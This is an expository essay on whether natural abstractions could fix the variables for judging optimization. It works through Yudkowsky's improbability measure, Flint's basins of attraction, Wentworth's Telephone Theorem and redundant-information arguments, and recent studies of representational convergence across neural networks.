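# Whether natural abstractions could fix the variables for judging optimization

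## Why verdicts about optimization depend on the description

Optimization, in the usual technical sense, means finding or bringing about whatever does best by some standard. A computer program optimizes when it finds the value of x that makes a formula as small as possible, and an engineer optimizes a nail factory by getting more nails out of it for the same money. Researchers in AI safety and in the theory of agents use the word more broadly, for any process that steers part of the world into a narrow range of outcomes. They want to be able to tell whether any given physical system does this, and how strongly, partly because much of the danger they see in powerful AI systems comes from how hard such systems could push the world toward a target. They have no agreed formal definition. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page by a research group that counts the definition among its core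 problems, says that people mostly know optimization when they see it.

An optimizer verdict is a judgment that a system does or does not optimize, or a figure for how strongly it does. Any such verdict starts from a description of the system, which is a choice of variables and the values they can take. One can describe a room by its temperature or by the position and velocity of every molecule in it. The description fixes the system's configuration space, the set of all states the system can be in under that description. Two people who describe the same system with different variables can reach different verdicts without either making an arithmetic mistake. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture about which facts reach distant observers, gives some reason to hope that the world itself determines the right variables. To see whether it could, one needs to know exactly where the variables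 enter the judgment.

### Improbability, counted in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure optimization by how improbable its results would otherwise be. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, and a measure over the outcomes, which in simple cases just counts them. Take the outcome that came about, add up all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. This gives the chance that a random draw would have done as well. Such chances quickly become tiny, so Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

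optimization power = log₂ (1 / probability of an outcome at least as good)

If only one random draw in a million would match the result, the process that produced it scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of optimization. In a smaller example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and log₂(8/2) = 2.

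However, the count of eight outcomes depends on how an observer chose to divide them. Suppose a second observer splits each of the six inferior outcomes into ten variants and leaves the best two whole. There are now 62 outcomes, and the same achievement measures log₂(62/2), or about 4.95 bits, instead of 2. Using probabilities instead of counts fixes this particular case. If the ten variants share the probability that the undivided outcome had, the answer returns to 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accordingly replaces the count with a default probability distribution, and Yudkowsky also refers to a prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities. We can call this the reference distribution, meaning the probabilities that outcomes are assumed to have if the supposed optimizer is absent or inactive.

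*How to measure optimisation power* questions where these probabilities come from by asking what "a million random tries" is supposed to mean. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that nothing a system did would surprise someone who knew everything about it, so nothing would ever count as an optimizer. Another replied that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimization process, whatever one actually believes. That seems a fair reply about omniscience, but somebody still has to supply the conditional probabilities, and somebody must already have decided what counts as a distinct outcome.

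Yudkowsky uses an example to show why the choice of variables matters. A single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, but by the second law of thermodynamics that bit must move elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. Disorder has therefore fallen over the variables people care about, but not over all the variables together. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind whose preferences did not divide the world into variables it cares about and a residue could never optimize at all. Here the variables come from the preferences, so the account works when we know whose preferences are at stake but is less helpful when we are trying to find out whether an unfamiliar system has any.

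### A tendency that survives interference

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by how it behaves over time. Such a system tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere within a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. For example, a ball placed anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls to the bottom, even if it is nudged as it rolls. The optimizing system here is the valley and the ball together, and Flint does not divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

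The essay's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. Starting from the estimate x = 1, it calculates the slope of that formula, 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, the one after that is about 1.008, and so on until the slope is almost zero, at roughly 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 1.8 while the program is running, the slope there is about 8.9, the next estimate is 1.791, and the program gradually returns to the same answer. Most programs would crash or print nonsense after such a change.

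Flint's starting set is every number the computer can represent, which is too broad for the code printed in the essay. A start just below zero leads to the negative root, a start at exactly zero stays there, and a start above about 22.4 overshoots by more at every step. But any start between zero and about 15.8 leads to the right answer, which is enough for the example.

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the system cope with a barrier across the slope, which gravity alone could not overcome. The system now reaches the same outcome despite more kinds of disturbance, so its degree of optimization is higher. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite in orbit, because it has no tendency to return to its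 old orbit after somebody pushes it into a new one.

Yudkowsky's measure gives the square-root program different scores depending on how precisely its estimate is recorded. In this example, estimates are ranked by their closeness to the true root, and all values are treated as equally likely beforehand. If the estimate is recorded in hundredths, from 0.01 to 10.00, the program ends on the best of 1,000 values, which earns about 10 bits. If it is recorded in thousandths over the same range, the program ends on the best of 10,000, which earns about 13.3 bits. The additional 3.3 bits correspond to one more correct decimal place, but the choice of variables determines whether that decimal place counts.

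Flint's definition may also depend on the description, even though it is based on robustness rather than improbability, which Yudkowsky's uses. A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that dynamical systems theory already has the concept, called an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin cannot, by the definition of a basin, stop it from reaching the target. If the reviewer is right, the definition requires only a basin and a much smaller target set, both of which are subsets of a configuration space that somebody chose.

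### Ten idle bits

A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that one can make any system's basin of attraction as large as one likes without changing the size of the target set. One can do this by adding variables that play no part in the system's behaviour and having the dynamics set them to zero at every step.

A system cycles through four states: A goes to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. It may start in any of the four, and after one step it may still be in any of the four. The range of possible states has not narrowed, so the system shows log₂(4/4) = 0 bits of optimization, and nobody would call it an optimizer. If we add ten bits to its description, each of which can start as 0 or 1 but turns to 0 at the next step and stays there, the original four states still cycle as before. But there are now 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 possible starting states, and only four remain after one step, which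 gives log₂(4,096/4) = 10 bits of apparent optimization. Adding twenty bits instead would give 20. The system with ten added bits even passes the test of interference, because if someone flips one of them, it returns to 0 one step later. It has therefore gained ten dimensions along which it resists disturbance.

The commenter admitted that the example was facetious and added a more everyday one, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero and does nothing else. If the variable is larger, the program counts as a stronger optimizer, even though its task is no harder in any ordinary sense.

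The mistake may be to count states. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* holds that comparing the size of the basin with the size of the target tacitly assumes that all configurations are equally likely, and that we should compare the probabilities of the two sets instead. A system that moves from a large but improbable set into a small but probable one has done nothing remarkable, since it was likely to end up there anyway. If the idle bits nearly always start at zero, the reference distribution is already concentrated on the target, so the score is close to zero. If they start at random, the score still includes the 10 bits. The proposal is an improvement, but it does not settle whether the idle bits belong in the description.

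Flint's account allows a different response. In discussing a computer that runs gradient descent (the downhill method of the square-root program), Flint warns against taking the configuration space to be the set of numbers the program searches. Flint says the analysis must start from the physical configurations of the computer's atoms, so that one always studies a complete system and never an inert piece of it that something outside is optimizing. This blocks the simplest version of the objection, because idle bits that exist only on paper are not part of any physical configuration and so nobody may add them. It does not block the version in which the machine really contains ten spare memory cells and a circuit that clears them, since those cells are as physical as the rest.

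A strict demand for physical completeness seems to rule out optimization altogether. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that entropy in a closed system does not decrease, and gave the example of a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box of earth and air. The atoms in the box can be arranged in vastly more ways after the mushroom has grown and given off its heat than before, even though the grown mushroom looks like a narrow target. The general reason is that the laws of classical mechanics carry distinct exact states to distinct exact states, as the four-state cycle does, so 4,096 exact starting states become 4,096 exact later ones. When a circuit clears ten memory cells, the differences between their old contents pass into the motion of the surrounding atoms as heat, as in Yudkowsky's photon example. The range of possible states therefore narrows only in a description that leaves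 out the heat. Flint considers stipulating an external power source, and a system that can release its heat outside may really narrow that range, but this gives up the closed boundary with which the definition began.

The finest physical description makes every closed system look like the four-state cycle, and an arbitrary coarser one can make the four-state cycle look like an optimizer, so something has to pick out a description in between. A third commenter said that in practice observers rely on a feeling that the target set forms a natural class. "All the furniture is in the house" seems to people like one kind of situation, but an equally long random list of atomic arrangements does not. The commenter added that this feeling depends on the data the observer has seen before. People then build systems around the classes they find natural, and later observers learn from a world full of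 those systems and come to find the same classes natural. Agreement among observers could therefore result from this loop, and would not by itself show that they had discovered a real feature of the world.

### What variables tell about each other

To put the matter more exactly takes four quantities from information theory, all of them measured in bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. It is the probability-weighted average of log₂(1/p) over the variable's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, less than the 1 bit of a fair coin, because its outcome is easier to guess. If all the starting states of the padded system are equally likely, its entropy is 12 bits before the first step and 2 bits afterwards.

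Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. The suit of a card drawn at random from an ordinary pack has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the card's colour leaves two equally likely suits, so the conditional entropy of the suit given the colour is 1 bit. The difference, also 1 bit, is the mutual information between suit and colour, which measures how much knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information can be small without being zero. If an informant names the colour but is wrong one time in four, 0.81 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour remain, so the mutual information between report and colour is 0.19 bits. Mutual information can also fall to zero once a third variable is known. If two people each write down the result of the same fair coin toss, their notes share 1 bit, but someone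 who saw the coin learns nothing more about one note by reading the other.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average of log₂(p/q), weighted by p, where p is the probability of an outcome under the true distribution and q is its probability under the other. Roughly, it measures how much is lost by relying on the wrong distribution. If someone thinks a coin is fair when it lands heads three times in four, the divergence is 0.19 bits. If they think a fair coin lands heads three times in four, it is 0.21 bits, so the order of the distributions matters. The 0.19 bits matches the mutual information for the informant's report because the report moves a listener from even odds on the colour to three to one, and mutual information is the average KL divergence between what one believes after learning something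 and what one believed before.

The padded system's entropy falls by 10 bits in one step, while the entropy of the bare four-state cycle does not fall. After the step, the KL divergence of the padded system's distribution from a uniform distribution over all 4,096 states is 10 bits, compared with zero for the corresponding figure in the bare cycle. Both quantities therefore depend on the choice of variables. Padding does not change the mutual information between the states before and after the step, which is 2 bits in both systems. In the bare cycle, the later state determines which of the four states came before. The ten extra bits add nothing to this, because they all become zero whatever their earlier values were.

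This suggests choosing variables by the information they pass on, but the square-root program's result doesn't depend on its starting estimate either, since starting at 1.0 and starting at 1.8 lead to the same number. A rule that discarded every variable whose initial value leaves no later trace would therefore discard both the idle bits and the program's current estimate, which is the variable the program optimizes. To separate the two cases, mutual information must be measured with something other than the variable's initial value. Replacing the 2 in the program with another number changes the final estimate, so someone who reads the output at the far end of a cable learns which number went in. The ten zeros carry no such information because they are zeros whatever the number is.

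### What would make a description privileged

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that in most of the world, noise wipes out nearly all information about a given part before it travels far. What survives is a low-dimensional summary, called a natural abstraction, that leaves traces in many distant things. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their collisions scramble the details of their motion so fast that a distant instrument can measure little beyond the temperature, the pressure and a few similar quantities. Under the hypothesis, different observers will settle on the same summaries as their concepts because they have only those traces to learn from, whether they are people from different cultures or machines that nobody trained to think as people do. Later work tries to make the idea exact using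 variables called natural latents.

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it would have to yield a privileged description to settle which variables we should use when judging whether a system is an optimizer. A description is privileged if it is selected by a rule that doesn't mention the verdict, and if all qualified observers who apply the rule select the same description.

Choosing the variables is circular if the reasons for the choice can mention the verdict. A person who looks for the variables in which a system narrows the most will find optimization everywhere, and will rate the cycle with twenty idle bits above the cycle with ten. It is also circular to assume that trees optimize and bottle caps do not, then adjust the variables until the calculations agree. That may be a sensible way to discover what people mean by "optimization", but it cannot tell them whether they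 are right about a doubtful case.

The demand for agreement depends on which observers count as qualified. They may have to meet stated conditions, such as having enough data or access to the same region of the world, but those conditions cannot include sharing the other observers' concepts. Otherwise, the feedback loop of the third commenter would be enough to satisfy the demand. The description must be observer-independent, meaning that it is the same for every qualified observer, whatever concepts that observer began with. Two descriptions can count as the same even if their labels differ. If one observer records a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, each can recover the other's figures exactly, so the difference should not affect any verdict.

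Flint's rule of starting from the physical configurations does rather well by this standard. It doesn't mention the verdict, and competent physicists would largely agree on how to apply it. But no closed system narrows at all under the description it selects, so a description can be privileged and still be useless for judging optimization. The rule of going by what seems natural doesn't mention the verdict either, but it produces agreement, if at all, only among observers with similar histories. Another proposal, made alongside the dummy-variable objection, was to choose the configuration space by Occam's razor, in the hope that any two observers would then agree on the amount of optimization to within a constant. Its proposer immediately conceded that the result would probably still depend on the observer's prior assumptions, and that guaranteeing such agreement might be impossible. Natural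 abstractions come with a rule stated only in terms of information and distance, with no reference to goals, targets or optimizers. This rule also discards most of the molecular detail that makes Flint's rule fail.

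## The view that information reaching distant places fixes the variables

In the party game Telephone, players stand in a line and each whispers to the next what they think they heard. After one whisper, the second player may have narrowed the word to "dish" or "fish", but by the end of a long line the word is usually lost. The last player may still guess roughly how long the message was, because people pass on length more reliably than content. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth models the whole physical world this way. Physics is local, so a thermometer across the kitchen from a hot toaster can register the toaster's temperature only through the layers of air in between. If only certain quantities survive a long series of layers, distant observers can learn nothing else about the toaster, so those quantities are the obvious candidates for the variables to describe it with.

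### What survives a long chain

M₀ is the source, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are the successive layers. Each layer must screen off the earlier ones, so that once M₂ is known, M₁ and M₀ don't help predict M₃. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain. Wentworth constructs one by drawing nested boundaries around the source, so that anything leaving it must cross each boundary. The boundaries can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of a sealed box.

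The theorem concerns the mutual information between the source and each layer, written I(M₀; Mₙ). We can split the information that two neighbouring layers jointly hold about the source in two ways, where the bar means "once this is known":

I(M₀; Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ)

I(M₀; Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The last term of the first line is zero, because Mₙ screens off the source from Mₙ₊₁. Setting the two lines equal gives the loss at each step:

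I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0

Information about the source therefore never grows along the chain, a fact known as the data processing inequality. Since it also never falls below zero, it must approach a limit, and near that limit each further loss must be tiny.

Suppose a message in a game of telephone has two independent features, each worth 1 bit: it is long or short, and it means yes or no. Each player copies the length perfectly but gets the answer wrong one time in ten. Of the original 2 bits, 1.53 remain after the first whisper, 1.32 after the second, 1.08 after the fifth and 1.008 after the tenth. The total approaches 1 bit, all of it about length. Even a small error rate per whisper removes almost all the information about a feature over a long line, so at a distance a feature either comes through almost perfectly or disappears.

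The remaining step is to show what carries the surviving information. Leon Lang proved an exact version, for variables with finitely many values, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. If nothing is lost between two layers, then Mₙ adds nothing about the source for someone who knows Mₙ₊₁. For any two values that can occur together, this means

P(M₀ | mₙ) = P(M₀ | mₙ, mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | mₙ₊₁)

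The first equality holds because Mₙ screens off the source, and the second because no information was lost. Two neighbouring players, each using only their own message, would therefore make the same forecast of the original message, and that forecast passes down the line unchanged. Wentworth calls this kind of equality, between quantities computed from successive layers, a deterministic constraint.

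The equality need hold only in the limit, and Wentworth gives an example in which it never holds exactly. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. If each cut adds an independent error of about 1 mm, twenty rounds produce about a million pieces, and a typical piece differs from the original by about 4.5 mm. Their average differs by only about 1 mm, however many more rounds follow, because the errors from later rounds largely cancel. No single piece preserves the original length, but the averages of successive rounds get closer and closer to each other.

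For a box of gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions scramble the motion of individual molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, so they can carry information over long periods. Wentworth uses these three quantities, or equivalently the temperature, density and pressure, as the variables for describing the gas.

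One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* found half of this close to tautological, since anyone can replace a message with the forecast it supports and lose nothing. The same reader's more damaging objection was that the theorem keeps one end of the chain fixed and moves the other away. Someone predicting many different distant things from one nearby object might need a different summary for each, and might then be unable to discard any information about the object.

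### One summary for the whole system

Wentworth's answer, *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), defines abstractions by information that is repeated in many places instead of information that reaches distant ones. For example, the average velocity of a hundred or so atoms in a patch of a spinning gear's surface, together with their distance from the axle, gives a fairly precise estimate of the gear's rotation speed. Any other patch would give nearly the same estimate. The jitter of a particular atom can't be estimated from other patches in this way. On this account, rotation speed is a good abstraction because an observer can learn it in many places and use it to make predictions in many others.

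To make this exact, Wentworth imagines replacing the state of one patch with a new one drawn at random, using the probabilities given the states of the other patches. The new patch will have different jitter but will turn at the same speed as the rest. He then imagines repeating this with one patch after another for a long time. The information about the original gear that survives is its redundant information.

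With only two variables, a coin and a written record of how it landed, redrawing each from the other preserves the original result indefinitely if the record is always right. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a one in ten chance of introducing an error, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about the original result remains.

Anything that the Telephone Theorem preserves should also survive this process. If information passes through many layers, each layer is enough to determine it, so the others still determine it if one is discarded. The same redundant information then works for every sequence of layers, which answers the objection about different distant targets. Wentworth also argued that distant parts of the system are statistically independent given this information. For example, once the gear's rotation speed is known, the rattling in one patch provides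 no information about the rattling in a distant one. Wentworth's later theory of natural latents states both properties, independence and recoverability from each part, as conditions with a measurable error.

The two halves of this argument are not equally secure. The independence claim relies on an intermediate theorem that interactions remain local after conditioning on the redundant information. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) report in *Natural Abstractions* that Wentworth now considers the proof of that theorem incorrect. They only sketch the other half, that telephone summaries are functions of redundant information, and say it still needs a formal proof. The definition of redundant information also needs a stricter standard of repetition. If every variable in a system had exactly one duplicate, all of the system's information would count as redundant, however trivial.

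### How small the summary is

The derivation does not limit how much information survives. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that Wentworth sometimes cited the Telephone Theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, although it holds equally well in a chain that preserves every detail for ever. The four-state cycle is such a chain, since all 2 bits survive and the "summary" is the complete state. A closed box of gas that obeys classical mechanics is another, if it is described exactly, and its "summary" would be the position and velocity of every molecule.

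Wentworth accepted the objection. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, but he conceded that he had not shown this and that it was arguably false in general. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he calls the basic claim about low-dimensional summaries more or less proven, then admits a few lines later that he has yet to address the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner list the claim that most information in our universe is not redundant as a separate claim, and give locality, noise and chaos as the reasons.

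Those reasons apply only to observers with incomplete knowledge. Wentworth's example is a set of billiard balls, whose long-run paths are very sensitive to the starting position of every ball. An observer who lacks precise data on even one ball must eventually treat all the paths as random. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, described the consequence for a box of gas. Someone who could simulate the whole box exactly could predict the velocity of molecule 57 in the distant future. Everyone else, including a mind far more intelligent than any human, can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy. Being somewhat cleverer does not reveal a second kind of energy that improves the forecast. For gases, at least, this is a strong argument that very different observers would need the same variable.

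Soares doubted that Wentworth's mathematics extended the argument beyond gases. The version of the theorem he examined requires infinitely many variables, and he constructed a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. Since the world contains only finitely many windows, he could not see what the theorem implied about the concept of a window. He also objected to another theorem, with which Wentworth hoped to show that summaries take a simple mathematical form. That theorem assumes that a small summary of the observations exists, which Soares thought was the thing that needed explaining.

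Wentworth called the second problem a great big gap that he had overlooked. On the first, he said that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases, and that finite approximations had become a main focus of his work. The redundancy essay contains one finite example in which a summary lasts a long time. The example alternates between redrawing the length of a stick from many measurements of it and redrawing the measurements from the length. With a million measurements, a hundred rounds move the average by only about 1.4 per cent of the error in a single measurement. After a million rounds the drift exceeds that error, and the original length is effectively lost. Because a finite system can preserve a summary for a long time but not for ever, somebody has to decide how long the summary must last.

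Soares also expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and aims would determine which of them it used. If so, many variables would be acceptable, and much of the choice among them would depend on the observer.

### Steering something far away

In 2022 Wentworth applied the theorem to optimization. He began with the usual picture of an agent separated from its environment by a boundary. Influences that cross the boundary into the agent are observations, and those that cross it outwards are actions, which steer something in the environment.

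He found three faults in this picture. First, molecules all over the surface of a human body constantly collide with molecules of air. These collisions cross the boundary, but hardly anyone would call them actions or observations. Second, the boundary moves. Drivers often identify with the car, and people who lose a limb stop regarding it as part of themselves. Third, one can draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses it outwards an action, and declare that the rock "wants" to do exactly what it does. The rock then counts as a perfect optimizer of its own actions.

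Wentworth's remedy is to consider only optimization at a distance, where many intermediate layers separate the optimizer from the variables it steers. The distance can be in time. When someone plans a party weeks ahead, the layers are the states of the world on the days in between. By the Telephone Theorem, the planner and the party can affect each other only through information that makes it through all those layers. Wentworth therefore redefines actions as the summary that travels from the agent to the distant target, and observations as the summary that travels back.

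On this view, collisions between hair and air can be ignored, except for their contribution to a few quantities such as temperature. The exact boundary also matters less. Information that reaches distant places is present in every layer along the way, so drawing the boundary at the skin or at the bodywork of the car gives the same summary. The rock no longer counts as an optimizer, because a room develops in much the same way with or without a rock in the corner.

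Distance is not the only requirement. Wentworth added that an optimizer must also cope with changes in its environment, which this proposal does not cover, and that the proposal does not fully settle which boundaries are best, for example when a person presses buttons according to the state of a rock. One reader objected that bacteria follow chemicals that are right next to them. Wentworth replied that bacteria, like most agents that persist, optimize their own future state, which is far away in time. Another reader asked about an agent that cares, even instrumentally, only about things close to itself. Wentworth answered that he would probably not care about such an agent, since it would stay in its corner of the universe. That answer concerns which optimizers matter to other people and gives no reason to deny that the agent optimizes.

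A third reader thought the rock was too easy a case. The difficult cases are unfamiliar systems that pursue a goal badly, and a distant observer may see no steering in them.

Wentworth had earlier raised an objection of his own, when a colleague, Adam Shimi, first suggested that distance might be important. An agent that wants something far away must prefer some of its present actions to others. Dynamic programming, a method of working backwards from a goal one step at a time, converts the distant preference into a preference about actions:

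u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here u(X) is the value of the distant outcome X, and u′(A) is the value the agent should expect from action A. Suppose a party is worth 1, no party is worth 0, and sending invitations raises the chance of a party from 0.1 to 0.9. The planner then behaves exactly like someone who assigns a value of 0.9 to sending invitations and 0.1 to not sending them. If every agent that optimizes a distant outcome also optimizes its own actions, distance may seem not to help fix the variables.

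Wentworth answers that the conversion need not work in the other direction. He did not prove this when he proposed the idea, but the rock is a simple case. Suppose its atoms could vibrate in a million different ways, all of which leave the far side of the room in the same condition. Then, for any u, the expected value of the distant outcome is the same for all million. So no goal about the far side of the room can reproduce the rock's supposed preference for the vibration that actually occurs. Far fewer things can count as optimizing the far side of a room than as optimizing their own actions, which nearly anything does under some description.

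### Bits of optimization fade with distance

Wentworth then proved a theorem about how much optimization can reach a distant target. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of the 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, so the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. Each of those slots now has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/16. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is log₂((1/4)/(1/16)) = 2 bits, which Wentworth counts as 2 bits of optimization.

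For the general case, let Dₙ be the KL divergence between two distributions over layer n, one with the optimizer at work and the other a reference distribution. The theorem assumes that only the optimizer differs between the two cases, so each layer responds to the one before it in the same way in both. We can again split a joint quantity in two ways:

divergence over layers n and n+1 = Dₙ + average divergence of Mₙ₊₁ given Mₙ

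divergence over layers n and n+1 = Dₙ₊₁ + average divergence of Mₙ given Mₙ₊₁

The last term of the first line is zero because the layers respond in the same way in both cases. The last term of the second line is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Hence Dₙ₊₁ ≤ Dₙ, and the bits of optimization can only stay the same or fall as the effect travels outward. As one reader pointed out, information theorists already knew this result and use it to derive a form of the second law of thermodynamics.

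Suppose someone now drives the box along a bumpy road, and each bump has an even chance of throwing the marble into a random slot. After one bump, the four original slots have a probability of 5/32 each and the other twelve have 1/32 each, so the 2 bits have fallen to 0.45. After a second bump, only 0.12 bits remain. But suppose a passenger wrote down before the journey whether the marble was on the lower side, and others copied the note without error. Without the shaking, the note would have recorded the lower side one time in four. Now it always does, which is worth log₂(4) = 2 bits. The note therefore preserves all 2 bits in a variable with two values, while the slot number is lost. In this example, the journey determines which variable to use for measuring the optimization.

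The bound can look wrong when a small action has enormous results. Someone might start a superintelligent system that transforms the world by sending a few lines of code to a remote server. If the code contains 200 characters, each drawn from 64 equally likely symbols, the sender has applied at most 1,200 bits of optimization. Wentworth accepted this consequence, reasoning that the measure counts only what the sender contributes. He added that specifying a particular goal for the new system would take more bits.

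The idle memory cells that made the four-state cycle look like an optimizer are less of a problem on this view. If nothing reads them, their contents reach distant places only as faint heat, and the cycle scores zero. If a cable carried their contents elsewhere, ten zeros would arrive instead of the ten random bits that would arrive under a random reference distribution, and all 10 bits would count. That seems right, because the circuit that clears the cells would then control something outside itself.

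### Whether different learners find the same variables

The argument so far concerns what information is available to distant observers, who might still organize it in different ways. Researchers can test this directly in neural networks. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers can compare the representations of networks that learned separately. By 2023 the evidence was mixed. Different image networks often developed similar internal features, but Chan, Lang and Jenner also cite work in which networks with the same design, given the same data in the same order, learned different representations.

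In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one statistical model of reality as they improve. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours according to an image model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then calculated what fraction matched. More capable language models matched the image models better.

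In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that learned from the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure still worked at that scale. In a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbour only because nothing more similar is available. When there are more pictures, the image model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at one per cent of the collection, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. The image and language models therefore form the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

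They also checked whether poor captions were the cause. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words. On a measure dominated by the main directions of variation, agreement between image and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of that between two image models. On a measure that uses the full ordering of distances, it was only 51 to 58 per cent.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can also look alike for purely statistical reasons. Several common similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and the best score among many tends to be high by chance. To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted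 only similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then vanished. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart they were. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbourhoods of that size, about one per cent of a small collection, again capture only broad categories.

The disagreement is partly about what should count as sharing a representation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that lost their trend differ from those that kept it in what they compare, as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of criteria under which they match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but concedes that researchers do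 not agree on what the models converge to. So whether two observers use the same variables also depends on the choice of description.

The natural abstraction hypothesis roughly predicts broad agreement, since it concerns a small summary and not every detail. However, Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the finer structure was not noise. Observers who learn from text seem to settle on one detailed description, and observers who learn from images on another. The two groups could agree that a house contains furniture but disagree about which arrangements of it are alike, and a verdict on optimization may depend on that. These comparisons are also indirect evidence for Wentworth's argument, because they do not test whether the shared features are the ones that carry information over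 long distances.

The main rival explanation is that the models agree because they learned from the same human culture. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to put online. A critic of the hypothesis argues that data from other sources or at other scales would probably lead to different concepts. Koepke and colleagues likewise expect broad agreement from models trained on overlapping internet data. Shared design may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.612 after training, against 0.864 for untrained models with random settings. Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates this measure, so the exact figures are hard to interpret. Still, a high score between two trained models cannot by itself show that they learned the same thing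 about the world.

A better test would use models that learn from something other than human descriptions. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models receive a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms. The two kinds represented small molecules similarly, and their agreement was closer than the best reported between language and image models. Materials models that predicted energy better also had representations more like the best performer's. The representations were fairly compact, needing about five dimensions for a collection of small molecules and about ten for more varied materials. Much of the data came from physical simulations, so shared captions and photographs probably don't explain most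 of this agreement.

Shared data in a broader sense remains a possible explanation, because most of the models that work from atomic positions were trained on the same collection of materials. One model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all those trained on materials, even one with almost the same design. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested the materials models on molecules very unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. On some measures the models agreed more closely about these unfamiliar molecules than about familiar materials, because they had all discarded much the same information.

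## The view that every verdict is relative to a chosen frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argues that every judgment about it is relative to a reference frame that the observer has to supply. For example, two observers could agree on every variable in a room and still disagree about whether its thermostat has a goal. One sees a device that seeks 20°C, and the other sees a switch that closes when a strip of metal bends. The paper argues that no measurement could settle such a dispute by itself. Agency in this sense is close to what Flint calls optimization, except that agency requires a separate agent.

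### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues adapt a definition of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. Under this definition, an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Before testing each condition, the observer must make a choice that the system does not determine, and these four choices together make up the frame.

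They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. The hand and the stick stay the same, but we may count the stick as part of what acts and senses or as an object in the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

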